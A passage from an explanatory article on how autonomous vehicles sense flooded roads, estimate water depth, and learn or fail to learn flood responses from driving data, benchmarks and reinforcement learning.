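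*Detecting Puddles and Standing Water* (Kunz, Silver and colleagues, 2020), a patent application that Waymo filed in December 2018, describes how a car could use missing laser returns to detect water. The software finds an area with few or no returns and looks it up in the stored map. If the map shows road there, the software reports standing water, with some level of confidence. The map may also record how strongly each stretch of road reflected the laser when it was surveyed, so the threshold for "too few returns" can vary by surface. According to the application, returns tend to disappear when the water is more than about 10 m away, which is useful because a car needs the warning at long range.

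Reflections can raise confidence that a surface is water. A laser pulse may bounce off the water, hit a tree and return by the same path. The lidar calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records a tree below the road. JPL found the same illusion in stereo images. Kunz and colleagues propose flipping these points back above the surface and checking whether they line up with a real tree in the camera image.

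The patent application shows that Waymo's engineers had the idea, but not that the company's cars use it. More than seven years before the San Antonio incident, though, the application mentioned cars stalling in standing water.

Floodwater is not the only cause of missing lidar returns. A building or parked car can block the laser, and *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) identifies wet roads as the main cause of lost road points in its driving data, because even a thin layer of water reflects the laser pulse away from the sensor. So a film that would hardly affect a slow car can leave the same gap in the lidar data as half a metre of floodwater. Waymo has patented a model that estimates road wetness from sensor and weather data and is trained to predict measured water-film thickness, according to Justia's *Patents Assigned to Waymo LLC*. That could help with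 aquaplaning and perhaps with explaining missing returns, but film thickness doesn't tell a car how deep a flood is.

Falling rain also causes errors, which differ between lidars. In a heavy-rain drive in *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023), a lidar with a wavelength of 905 nanometres recorded scattered false points from drops and splashes. One at 1,550 nanometres lost many points, and the rest were much dimmer, because water absorbs that wavelength more. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives the loss for a 905-nanometre lidar in heavy rain as about 35 decibels per kilometre. The round trip to water 50 m away is 100 m, so the loss is 3.5 decibels, which leaves about 45 percent of the light. A lidar can still work at 50 m in such rain, but weak echoes from the road become weaker.

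### Radar

The same survey gives a loss of only 10 decibels per kilometre for car radar at 77 gigahertz, which leaves almost 80 percent of the signal after the round trip. But a radar signal that gets through the rain may still not reveal water on the ground. Calm water presumably reflects most of a forward-facing radar's signal away from the car, as it does with light, and radar's coarse resolution makes it hard to outline a pool.

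Kunz and colleagues suggest using radar to detect water by the movement of its surface. Wind and vibration keep water moving, unlike a road, and this movement changes the frequency of the reflected signal (the Doppler effect). A ripple moving at 0.1 metres per second shifts a 77-gigahertz signal by only about 50 hertz, while a car's own motion at 40 mph shifts it by about 9,200 hertz. The software has to remove the larger shift precisely to find the smaller one. Kunz and colleagues also mention using radar to raise confidence in another sensor's detection, which seems more realistic.

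Spray from other vehicles might reveal water on the road, or it might produce false positives. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites one source that says spray can cause false detections, and a test in which most of the droplets were too small to send back a signal. According to the review, the result may depend on the amount of water and the shape of the tyres and vehicle.

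Radar measures water much better from directly above. *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy* (2026) tests cheap sensors as water gauges and finds that they measure the height of the surface to within a centimetre. The sensors operate in the 76 to 81 gigahertz band, which includes the frequency car radar uses. If the height of the road bed is known, a gauge over a low crossing could send the water's depth to approaching cars. A moving car has to detect the surface from far away and at a low angle.

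### Polarised and infrared cameras

Water reflects horizontally polarised light more strongly than vertically polarised light, so two cameras behind different polarising filters record different images of it. Nguyen and colleagues put a stereo camera on a car's roof, 1.77 m above the ground, with a horizontal filter over one lens and a vertical filter over the other. They drove 1,360 m on a country road and 780 m around a car park near roadworks, both in the Canberra area. They trained a statistical model on images in which they had marked the water by hand.

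On the road, the model found 86 percent of the water pixels, but only 38 percent of the pixels it marked as water were labelled water. Wet ground caused many of the errors because it also polarises light. The detection rate was around 90 percent between 3 and 10 m and then declined, to about 20 percent at 35 m in the car park. The paper's abstract reports successful detections at more than 100 m, but a car travelling at 40 mph needs reliable detection at 50 m. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that a practical system would also have to ignore insignificant amounts of water, perhaps by estimating depth from how the water's colour changes with viewing angle.

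The difference that the cameras look for shrinks with distance. In the table of mirrored light, the gap between horizontally and vertically polarised light falls from 21 percentage points at 10 m to 11 at 50 m, because water mirrors almost everything at very shallow angles. Light from the sky is also already polarised, by an amount that depends on the sun's position, and this can even reverse the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for the direction of view, the share of correct water pixels rose from 25 to 38 percent on the road but didn't improve in the car park, where trees blocked the sky.

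*A Multimodal Vision Sensor for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a simpler rule. The software relabels a road pixel as a water hazard if its light is at least 60 percent polarised. According to the Fresnel equations, light reflected off water under an unpolarised sky reaches that threshold only within about 6 m of a sensor mounted 2 m high. A clear sky can extend the range in some directions, but the rule looks more useful for slow robots than for cars at 40 mph.

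The NASA brief says water of any appreciable depth looks very dark to short-wave infrared cameras, even through fog, but surface reflections could limit their range and the method is unlikely to work at night. Thermal cameras, which record heat, are useful at night because water is then usually warmer than the land around it. NASA's researchers found that water appeared to darken with distance in thermal images and did not fully understand why. One likely reason is that distant water reflects the cold sky. Water may also stand out less in thermal images of city streets than off-road, because asphalt retains the day's heat too.

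### Measuring depth

A camera can measure the depth of water directly only if it receives light reflected from the road beneath. Nguyen and colleagues divide the light from a puddle into light reflected by the surface, light scattered by suspended particles and light from the bottom. In brown floodwater, the particles scatter or absorb the light before it reaches the road, so the middle of the water can look the same at 10 cm deep as at 60 cm. Vision-language models may be able to use the remaining clues, which are at the water's edges and on partly submerged objects such as kerbs and wheels.

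Cameras can measure the depth of clear water if the calculation accounts for how light bends at the surface. In *Water Hazard Depth Estimation for Safe Navigation of Intelligent Vehicles*, Rozsa, Golarits and Sziranyi (2021) match points on the bottom in two or more images. They calculate where each line of sight enters the water, bend it according to Snell's law and find where the lines cross. Ignoring the bending makes the bottom look shallower than it is, and the error grows with depth. With the correction, the average error over about 3,000 points was 2.15 cm, though most of those points were in water less than 10 cm deep.

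The method assumes still water and a visible bottom, and it works best when the camera looks down at 45 to 60 degrees from the vertical. For a camera 2 m up, that means water no more than 3.5 m ahead. A car can stop within that distance only if it is going no faster than about 13 km/h, and the length of its bonnet lowers that limit further. So the method could help a car that is already moving slowly towards a puddle, but the camera still couldn't see the bottom of a murky flood.

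Other sensors measure the water once the car has reached it. A patent examination on Prosecution Insights describes comparing a downward-facing sensor's height above the dry road with its height above the water. If an ultrasonic sensor sits 0.8 m above the road and measures 0.5 m to the water's surface, the water is 0.3 m deep. *Methods and apparatuses for vehicle wading safety* (Myers, Smith and Banvait, 2018) proposes sensors above or below the water that locate its surface and bottom. *Road water detection* (2020), another patent, describes inferring that a road is flooded from a change in tyre pressure. A car could use these measurements to back out before it floats, but it would get them too late to avoid entering the water.

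A stored map offers a way to estimate depth from a distance without looking through the water. The University of Texas at Austin states the principle as

road water depth = water surface elevation − road surface elevation

Kunz and colleagues turn this into a procedure for a car. The lidar finds the waterline from where the missing returns begin and end, and the map gives the road's elevation there. Still water is level, so its whole surface has that elevation. The software subtracts the elevation of the lowest mapped point of the road between the two edges to get the water's greatest depth, and this works whatever the water's colour. If the road is 20.00 m above the map's zero level at the waterline and 19.55 m above it at the lowest point, the water there is 0.45 m deep. In the box model, that is enough to float a 2,200 kg car.

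Misplacing the waterline makes the depth estimate wrong, by 5 cm for every 1 m along a road with a 5 percent slope. For the camera with 1,200 rows, one row covers about 0.6 m of level road at a distance of 50 m, so an error of three rows on that slope would change the estimate by roughly 9 cm. The far edge is easier to locate than the near one, because the road there rises to face the sensor, while the top of the slope can hide the near edge. But wet asphalt beside the pool, like the water itself, may return no laser light. The software would then place the waterline too high and overestimate the depth, which is safer than underestimating it.

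The map can also be wrong. If moving water has washed out the roadbed, the water is deeper than the calculation shows. Fast water may not be level, and a rising flood may be deeper by the time the car arrives. So a map-based estimate is most reliable in an underpass where water has pooled, and least reliable at a creek crossing, where the current adds to the danger.

Organizations other than robotaxi companies have already made detailed maps of dry roads. The University of Texas at Austin's *Road Elevation Model* (2023) covers 7,600 miles of road in Travis County, Texas, which includes most of Austin, with 690 million points, or about 56 per metre. Maidment's *Road Elevation Model* (2024) reports 3.8 billion points for the wider Austin district. The points come from lidar surveys, and the project combines them with forecasts or hydraulic models of the water surface to show which roads will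 flood and how deeply. *Assessment of Rapid Flood-Inundation Mapping in the Amite and Comite* applied a similar method to a state highway in Louisiana, using the outline of a flood and a lidar elevation map.

Elevation data can show, before it rains, how deep water could get in a dip in the road. *Dynamic Flood Risk Assessment Transportation Infrastructure* (Ahn) finds dips by filling each hollow in an elevation map to its brim and subtracting the original surface. The difference is the deepest standing water the dip can hold before it overflows. A car with these depths in its map could distinguish a dip that holds at most 8 cm, unless a creek floods the whole street, from one that could hold a metre. A related Ford patent, *Water depth detection for vehicle navigation* (Hakeem, Khalid and Mattar, 2018), describes software that determines the current and projected depth of water on road segments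 along and around a planned route.

### FRED, a dataset of flooded roads

Few public datasets show water hazards on roads, and some are no longer available. Puddle-1000, a set of 985 labelled images from 2018, became one of the main benchmarks for detecting water hazards. It went offline when the Australian storage service CloudStor closed. Nguyen and colleagues had also stored their videos there. Night-Puddle, a later set of images taken after dark, is hard to access from outside China. Neither puddle dataset included lidar or position data.

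Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) present *FRED*, the Flooded Road Environments Dataset, which they believe is the first dataset to record road water hazards with several kinds of sensor. They made most of the recordings after a major flood around Brisbane, Australia, in early 2025. They fitted a Renault Zoe with front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar and precise satellite and inertial positioning, and a person drove it as close to the water as was safe. Months later, the team drove through most of the same places when they were dry.

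Of the five sites, Cambogan, Dairy Creek and Holmview had serious flooding, Pullenvale had a stream running across the road, and Mount Cotton had what the researchers call puddle-like hazards. The dataset has about 5,340 samples, taken roughly ten times a second, which comes to just under nine minutes of driving. Neighbouring samples look almost the same, so the dataset is less varied than its size suggests. The labels divide each front-camera image of the flooded runs into road, water hazard and everything else, but don't give the water's depth. FRED can therefore test whether a system detects water, but not whether it can judge if a flooded road is passable.

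The researchers tested how well several networks outlined the water in the camera images, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = area marked correctly as water ÷ area that is water, marked as water, or both

Suppose a flood covers 1,000 pixels and a network marks 800, of which 600 are water. The score is the overlap divided by the combined area, 600 / (1,000 + 800 − 600), or 50 percent. In an image with no water, the network scores 100 percent if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks even one pixel. The average over all images therefore combines how well the network outlines water with how well it recognizes that there is none. A network that never marked any water would have an average score equal to the percentage of images without water.

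| Network | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Mount Cotton | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection attention | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 86.88 | 17.99 |
| GA-Nav, trained on RUGD | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 21.78 | 20.83 |
| GA-Nav, trained on RELLIS | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 23.0 | 7.62 |
| V-Flood | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 30.31 | 19.53 |
| YOLOv8 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 19.22 | 24.88 |

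Malone and colleagues trained only the network in the top row on FRED, using the Mount Cotton recording. It has a component that directs it towards parts of an image containing reflections. It scored 86.88 on that same recording, which mostly shows that it could fit its training images. On the other sites it scored between 6.93 and 31.06. This large drop is a case of distribution shift, but the cause is unclear because both the place and the type of water changed, from puddles to floods and a stream. V-Flood, which its developers trained on videos of urban floods, scored 43.42 at Dairy Creek without training on any of the sites. That suggests the type of water matters, though V-Flood did no better than about 20 at the other three sites with floods or a stream.

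GA-Nav was designed for off-road driving, and the test counted everything GA-Nav labelled "forbidden terrain" as water. YOLOv8, a general-purpose image network, was trained on a separate set of water images. The comparison is weak evidence about the best robotaxis, whose makers train on far more data and combine several sensors. It also didn't include a large vision-language model. It does show that a network can outline water very well in one flooded place and very badly in another.

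All the networks had trouble with distant water. In one pair of images from Cambogan, the network trained on Mount Cotton missed most of the flood at moderate range but outlined it fairly well close up. This weakness can have little effect on the average score. If a flood stretches from 10 m to 60 m ahead, the last 10 m fill only about 4 percent of its height in the image, so a network could miss that whole part and its score would barely drop. A score for driving would have to record the distance at which the network first marked the water.

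Networks also marked water where there was none, often on uneven or shadowed road. Malone and colleagues warn that such errors can cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes suddenly for no reason. A shadow looks like the dark side of a puddle, and JPL's cues from twenty years earlier also produced false detections when something resembled water. Lidar could help, because a shadow does not stop a laser pulse from returning.

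FRED includes the lidar data for such a check, but the published benchmarks use only images. The lidar on the Zoe would also have difficulty at 50 m. It is specified to detect a dark surface (one that reflects 10 percent of the light) at least 90 percent of the time only out to 45 m, so a missing return from beyond that may just mean the asphalt is too far away. The beams are 0.7 degrees apart vertically. If the lidar is 2 m above a level road and one beam meets the road at 50 m, the adjacent beams meet it at about 38 m and 72 m, and a 10 m pool can fit between them. Robotaxis may carry lidars with longer range and finer spacing, but any lidar has fewer beams on the road at greater distances.

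The researchers also tested whether floods make it harder for a car to recognise where it is, which it must know to estimate depth from a map. Eight methods matched camera images to earlier images of the same roads. All eight found the right place every time in dry conditions. In the flooded recordings, accuracy fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points on average for seven methods and by 18 for the other. The team recorded all the dry images of each site on a single day, but months passed between the dry and flooded visits, so other changes may have caused some of the drop. The test also counted any match within 10 m as correct, and on a 5 percent slope an error of 10 m changes the calculated depth by half a metre. A car with satellite positioning and lidar doesn't depend on image matching alone.

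## What driving data teaches about flooded roads, and what it leaves out

Detecting a flood only helps if the driving policy responds to deep water by stopping. Policies learn most of their behavior from recordings of people driving, so how a policy responds to floods depends heavily on how often those drivers encountered them and what they did.

### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Each training example pairs the car's data from one moment with what the driver did next. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset with a typical format. The input is images from eight cameras, a coarse instruction (go straight, left or right) and the car's movement over the past four seconds. The target is the car's path over the next five seconds, given as a position every quarter of a second.

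For each example, the training software measures how far the network's proposed path is from the recorded one, then adjusts the network slightly to shrink the gap. After millions of repetitions, the network can produce paths like a human driver's on roads it has never encountered. But the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons. If someone brakes for water, the network gets the images and the braking, and training has to find which part of the images mattered. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, estimates that a Tesla takes in about two billion tokens (small units of data) in 30 seconds. From these, the network must produce roughly two, for steering and for acceleration or braking. He warns that a network can learn spurious correlations from that much input.

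Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If floods make up a fraction p of them, then

average error = (1 − p) × error in ordinary driving + p × error in floods

Suppose that one situation in a million is a flood and that the policy chooses wrongly in 1 percent of ordinary situations. Its average error is 0.999999 percent if it handles every flood correctly and 1.000099 percent if it fails every one. Engineers would reduce the average a hundred times as much by cutting the ordinary error from 1 percent to 0.99 percent as by fixing every flood failure. Floods also have little influence on the network during training, although an example it handles badly changes it more than one it handles well.

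Flooded roads may make up about one mile in a million of driving data, which is a guess but a plausible one. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult scenes. Their software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, or roughly 0.03 percent of all the driving. Flooded roads are one example in one of their eleven categories, alongside roadside fires and badly degraded surfaces. If one in 300 of the miles they kept were flooded, floods would make up about one mile in a million.

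The same list shows that Waymo was searching its recordings for flooded roads by October 2025, six months before its car drove into the flood in San Antonio. So the company's data probably included some floods, and their rarity alone may not explain why the car kept going.

Tesla has even more driving to search. Its customers' cars can produce about 500 years of driving every day, according to Elluswamy (2025). If one part in a million of that were flooded road, it would come to more than four hours a day. Tesla keeps only a small part of this driving. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* mentions several ways to choose what to keep, including small networks that detect particular scenes and comparisons between what the driving network predicted and what happened. Such a comparison would catch a driver who turned round at a flood when the network predicted driving on, but it would miss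 a driver who went into the water as the network predicted, even if driving on was a mistake.

Once engineers have found some examples of floods, they can show them to the network more often. If floods made up one training example in a hundred, failing them all would add a percentage point to the average error, enough for training to reduce it. But a network shown the same few floods repeatedly mostly learns those particular floods. On FRED, a network scored 87 percent at the site where it had trained and no more than 31 percent elsewhere. Repeating examples also doesn't help if the drivers in them did the wrong thing.

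### Drift, and hazards that never appear

Imitation learning has a better-known weakness, which people sometimes confuse with the lack of floods in the training data. A policy that copies drivers well but not perfectly will drift a little, perhaps 20 cm towards the kerb. Careful drivers are rarely there, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse.

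Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert meets. Let J be the total cost of a drive, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

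The bound contains T² because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If the policy is completely lost from then on, it loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. Multiplying this chance by the number of lost steps, then summing over every possible t, gives at most T²ε. For a policy that errs once in 1,000 decisions, over a drive of 100 decisions, the bound is 10 lost steps and the sum is about 4.9. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1.

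Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the policy drive and ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), adds those situations and the expert's answers to the training data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. In their experiments it outperformed earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros. The bound becomes

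J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error in situations that the policies themselves reach during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. In ordinary lane-keeping, u is small because a competent driver can steer back within a few seconds, but in deep water it can be huge because nobody can steer a floating car back onto the road. Ross and colleagues note that u can grow in proportion to T in the worst case, which makes the bound grow with the square of T again.

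A more basic reason DAgger doesn't solve the flood problem is that it only adds situations the policy reaches. A policy that practises for a year on dry roads collects only dry-road corrections. Its ε may become tiny without a single example of floodwater, and it could still follow the centre of its lane into a creek.

Newer theory has softened the picture of drift without changing this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses plain imitation with a different measure of error, the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, the guarantee no longer worsens as drives get longer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

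(distance between the policy's drives and the expert's)² ≤ 2 log(|Π| ÷ δ) ÷ n

where n is the number of recorded drives and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The distance compares how probable each possible drive is under the two policies. If one drive in 100,000 meets a flood, a policy that fails every flood and otherwise copies perfectly is still extremely close to the expert. The guarantee can't rule out such a policy until n is well above 100,000.

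*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses a method related to DAgger. It trains a policy on what happened before and during moments when a human took over from the software, then lets it practise in reconstructions of the same scenes. One takeover at a flooded road could yield a lot of practice, but someone in the car has to notice the water and take over before the car reaches it. An empty robotaxi has nobody to do that, though a remote operator might supply a correction afterwards.

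### What people do at flooded roads

In August 2015, researchers watched a flooded back road near Nowra, in New South Wales, for almost two hours in daylight. A "road closed" barricade left room to drive past. The water was 10 to 30 cm deep and flowed slowly across about 50 m of road. *Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods*, by Gissing, Haynes and colleagues, reports that 84 percent of 154 motorists drove through the water. Those who did included the driver of a school bus full of children and the drivers of several emergency vehicles with no visible emergency. A few people drove through, turned round and drove back.

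A policy trained on recordings of this road would learn to drive through the water, and perhaps to steer around a closure sign. Driving through might have been physically safe for most of the vehicles here. The engineering limit for a small car in still water is 0.3 m, and nearly half the vehicles that drove through were four-wheel drives or SUVs. But the drivers couldn't see whether the roadbed was intact.

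Surveys suggest that Nowra was not unusual. Fanham (2020) reports that more than half of 2,184 Australian adults had driven or been driven through floodwater. The drivers were mostly on ordinary trips, such as going home from work, and many said they had considered the situation carefully. Among those who drove in, 90.7 percent reported no bad consequences. *The Flood-Related Behaviour of River Users in Australia* reports a lower share, with 35.7 percent of 676 people having driven through floodwater. Drivers in a survey on PreventionWeb recalled that about 64 percent of the other vehicles went through and only 2 percent turned round.

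These survey figures rely on drivers' memories and exclude people who drowned. Gissing and colleagues count 81 deaths in Australia from attempts to drive through floodwater in the 20 years to 2014, a small number compared with the crossings that must have taken place. This rarity is partly why the danger is hard to learn from driving recordings, since a crossing that kills one driver in many thousands looks safe in nearly all of them.

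Recordings of failed crossings are the most likely to be missing, because a car that loses power in the water may never upload its data. The data also leaves out drivers who heard the forecast and made the safest choice, which was to stay home.

Even when the training set includes a failed crossing, imitation learning can teach the wrong behavior. The network learns to copy the driver's path over the next few seconds, which runs steadily into the water before the car floats. Unless someone removes the example or marks it as one to avoid, training rewards the network for driving in as the person did. Copying bad driving is also a risk with ordinary data. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) shows examples of bad human driving in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from real recordings, and warns that they may mislead a policy trained to copy human drivers.

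Videos that people post of their own crossings are another source of data. Fazeli, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *Driving behaviour during flood and bushfire emergency evacuations*, searched YouTube for "driving through a flood" in each of 195 countries and kept 183 first-person videos. They rated the water as moderate in 140, minimal in 24 and severe in 19. Water entered the car in 20 videos, and the car floated or lost its balance in 18. The sample therefore includes failures, but the search terms favoured people who drove into the water over people who turned round.

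Other vehicles appeared on the road in 69 percent of the videos, so a policy trained on them might learn to follow the car ahead, as some people do. At Nowra, some drivers went in only after another vehicle had, and others turned back after seeing someone else turn back. Fazeli and colleagues also gave 700 Australians imaginary scenarios and asked whether they would drive through. Seeing others drive through multiplied the odds of a yes by 2.57. For someone with a 20 percent chance of saying yes without seeing others cross, that would raise the chance to about 39 percent.

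Following other vehicles through floodwater is sometimes reasonable. In the videos with other traffic, the water was severe in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent when there was no other traffic. The Waymo that took the deeper lane in Atlanta might have done better to follow the cars in the shallower one. But the vehicle ahead may be a truck that can cross water deep enough to float a small car.

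Copying the car ahead can also teach a self-driving car to stop for the wrong reason. Many recordings of people stopping at floods probably show them at the back of a queue, so the car could learn to stop for brake lights instead of water. That would not help a robotaxi that reaches the water first.

Some of the human data shows caution. In the imaginary scenarios, people chose to drive through only 24 percent of the time on average, and the odds of driving through high water were 0.13 times the odds for low water. In *Why take the risk?*, two-thirds of participants said they would stop and assess the situation, though 21 percent of those still intended to drive through. Recordings of drivers who actually stop and look before reaching the water would be valuable training material. People are probably less cautious on the road than they say they would be, as the drivers at Nowra suggest, but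 the water in the scenarios was often deeper than the water at Nowra.

Most of this evidence comes from the Australian public. It is more relevant to Tesla, which learns from its customers' driving, than to Waymo. Waymo's public dataset comes from its own vehicles, driven partly by people and partly by software, and those human drivers may well be more cautious around water than the public.

### The puddle and the empty lane

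The best-known argument for learning from people anyway is the puddle example from Elluswamy's October 2025 talk. To avoid the puddle, the Tesla had to enter the oncoming lane. That is usually a bad idea, but the road ahead was visibly clear, and the car drove around the puddle. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy called the choice between the puddle and the other lane a "tiny trolley problem". Even seeing no oncoming car doesn't settle the choice, because something may be blocking the view.

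The same argument might extend to floods. Drivers go further out of their way to avoid a large puddle than a small one, and presumably further still when they can't see the bottom. A network trained on millions of such choices could learn how hard to try to avoid water, given how bad it looks. A flood would be the extreme case, where the right response is to turn round. The network wouldn't need to have seen a flood to learn this, just as it doesn't need to have seen a particular puddle to steer around it. Writing a rule for every combination of depth, visibility, traffic and escape route, by contrast, would be very hard.

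This argument is serious, and Fazeli and colleagues' experiment gives it some support, since people were less willing to cross deeper water. Elluswamy also described a Tesla that braked hard for a skidding car before that car hit the barrier and bounced back, so trained networks can respond sensibly to early signs of an unusual event. But he credited that success to a large amount of data covering rare cases, which makes it better evidence that a network can learn from rare examples than that it can do without them.

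The driver in Elluswamy's example can avoid the puddle by using a dry lane. When water covers the whole road, the correct action is to stop or turn round, which puddles almost never require. A network that has only learned to choose the better lane may therefore drive into the shallower side of a flood.

The danger doesn't grow smoothly with depth. In the UNSW tank, the Yaris kept most of its grip up to 0.35 m of water and had none at 0.56 m. A driver who goes through 5, 10 and 20 cm of water experiences more spray and drag each time. Extrapolating from those crossings, the driver would expect a rougher one at 50 cm, with little warning that the car could float.

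It is also unclear what the network has learned to avoid. People steer round puddles to keep the car clean, to avoid splashing pedestrians or because a pothole may be hiding underneath. The visible size of the water would be a good enough guide for all of these, but it is a poor guide to depth, since a wide sheet of water can be 3 cm deep and a narrow dip can hold a metre. A blogger writing as qwagrox objects that the network may only have linked dark, reflective patches with steering, and would also swerve for a sheet of black plastic. That is speculation about Tesla's network, but a test could settle it.

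The matched scenes of different depth would also work as a test here, set on Elluswamy's road with water across both lanes. If the car drives through the shallow water and stops at the deep water, its puddle avoidance extends to floods. If it slows down but drives through both, it has learned to be careful around puddles but not to stop for floods.

Elluswamy wrote that, when trained on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value", Teslarati reported. At a flooded crossing, those values include getting home from work, and people may accept the risk of driving through the water for themselves. But a company that sends out thousands of cars with the same policy would take that risk at every flood the cars encounter.

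### How many floods are enough

One successful puddle says little about how often a policy would fail. Suppose that it fails in a fraction p of floods and that testers try it on n floods picked at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

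| Floods tested without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a fleet handled 200 floods without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 15 cars would end up in the water if the fleet met 1,000 floods in a wet year. A single failure among the 200 would raise the upper limit to about 2.4 percent.

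The calculation assumes that the floods are independent and typical of those the cars will meet. Two hundred clips from one storm or one street provide much less evidence than clips of two hundred separate floods. FRED has about 5,340 samples, but they come from only five sites. If each site is treated as one flood, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent even after a perfect record on all five. Tests on shallow urban floods, however many, would not provide much evidence about how a car would handle a fast creek crossing.

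If engineers could show that a network estimates water depth accurately, and that changing this estimate changes whether the car stops, they could reasonably be confident in it after seeing fewer floods. Without such evidence about how the policy works, they have little more than the outcome counts in the table.

### Tests on rare scenes

Xu and colleagues' dataset was built to test learned policies on rare events. It contains 4,021 recorded segments, with 1,505 held back for testing. In each segment, trained raters find the moment when the driver has to make an important decision and score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more when several faults coincide.

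A model proposes a path from the same moment. If it stays close enough to one of the rated paths, it gets that path's score. Further away, the score falls quickly, but never below 4. This is fairer than measuring the distance to what one driver did, since a scene can have several good paths. The two measures also rank entries differently in practice. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored well below most others on the measure based on raters' scores.

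For floods, though, the scoring has two limitations. At 40 mph, a path counts as close enough if, after five seconds, it is within 7.2 m of a rated path, measured along the road. If the rated path stops 3 m before the water, a model that stops 4 m into the water can get the same score. The test also ends with the proposed path, so it doesn't show what the water would do to the car.

Even in this collection of rare scenes, the average score can hide failures on floods. Suppose that 1 percent of the test scenes were floods and a model fell from a score of 10 to the minimum of 4 on every one. Its average would drop by only 0.06. The best model that Xu and colleagues discuss, Poutine, scored 7.986, and the next best scored 7.779, so the leading model could fail every flood and still rank first. A separate score for floods would be more useful, but it would need many more flood scenes. With only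 about 15 in the test, a model that passed every one could still have a failure rate as high as 18 percent.

Training on rare scenes did improve overall scores. On a separate internal test, a simplified Waymo model's score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on the dataset, and to 7.39 with more cameras and several attempts at each scene. The gains are modest and don't show whether the model improved at floods or only at more common problems, such as pedestrians and busy intersections.

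### Rewards in place of examples

Developers increasingly add reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), developers usually train a policy by imitation first, so that it drives like a competent person. They then use reinforcement learning to improve it on rare and dangerous cases, where recordings are sparse and people respond inconsistently. This second stage can in principle fix the problem at Nowra, because developers can reward the policy for staying out of the water, regardless of what most drivers did.

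Reinforcement learning has produced strong results on general driving. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier methods, even those with large-scale imitation learning, had a success rate of zero on a set of long, complex routes in the CARLA simulator. Adding reinforcement learning produced a much more capable driver. On Waymo's rare scenes, the models Poutine and AutoVLA both improved with reinforcement learning, but Poutine gained much more. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to its reward, which was the raters' score itself, whereas AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. The two models also used different training data, but the explanation is plausible. It implies that a policy improves at whatever its reward measures.

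*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, goes further and does not copy human driving. A "teacher" policy first learns to drive in simulated traffic through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The simulations use 922,703 recorded scenes, but only to set up each scene and its destination. The teacher is penalized for serious safety failures and rewarded for reaching its goal and for safe, legal and comfortable driving. A second network, which uses only cameras, then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths. On NAVSIM, this network scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and a version with extra simulated scenes scored 95.3.

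A policy can now outperform the human drivers in the recordings, at least on this benchmark. But the teacher's description of the world covers only its own car, other road users, the map and the traffic lights, so it doesn't include water. If a recorded street were flooded, the teacher would treat it as dry and drive normally. The camera network would then be trained on an image of the flood paired with a path straight through it, and would learn that water makes no difference. A network that copies people at least gets examples of drivers slowing down for puddles.

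## Whether models trained on text and images bring knowledge of floods to driving

Unlike DriveZero's teacher, a vision-language model starts with knowledge of water. Before it is used for driving, it trains on an enormous collection of text and captioned pictures, which presumably includes flood warnings, driving manuals and photographs of stranded cars. If asked whether to drive into a flooded underpass, it will normally answer no and give sensible reasons.

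Text also has a different bias from driving recordings. Most recordings of flooded roads show cars getting through the water, while newspapers mainly report the cars that floated away. A model trained on those reports may therefore be more cautious about floods than one trained only on human driving.

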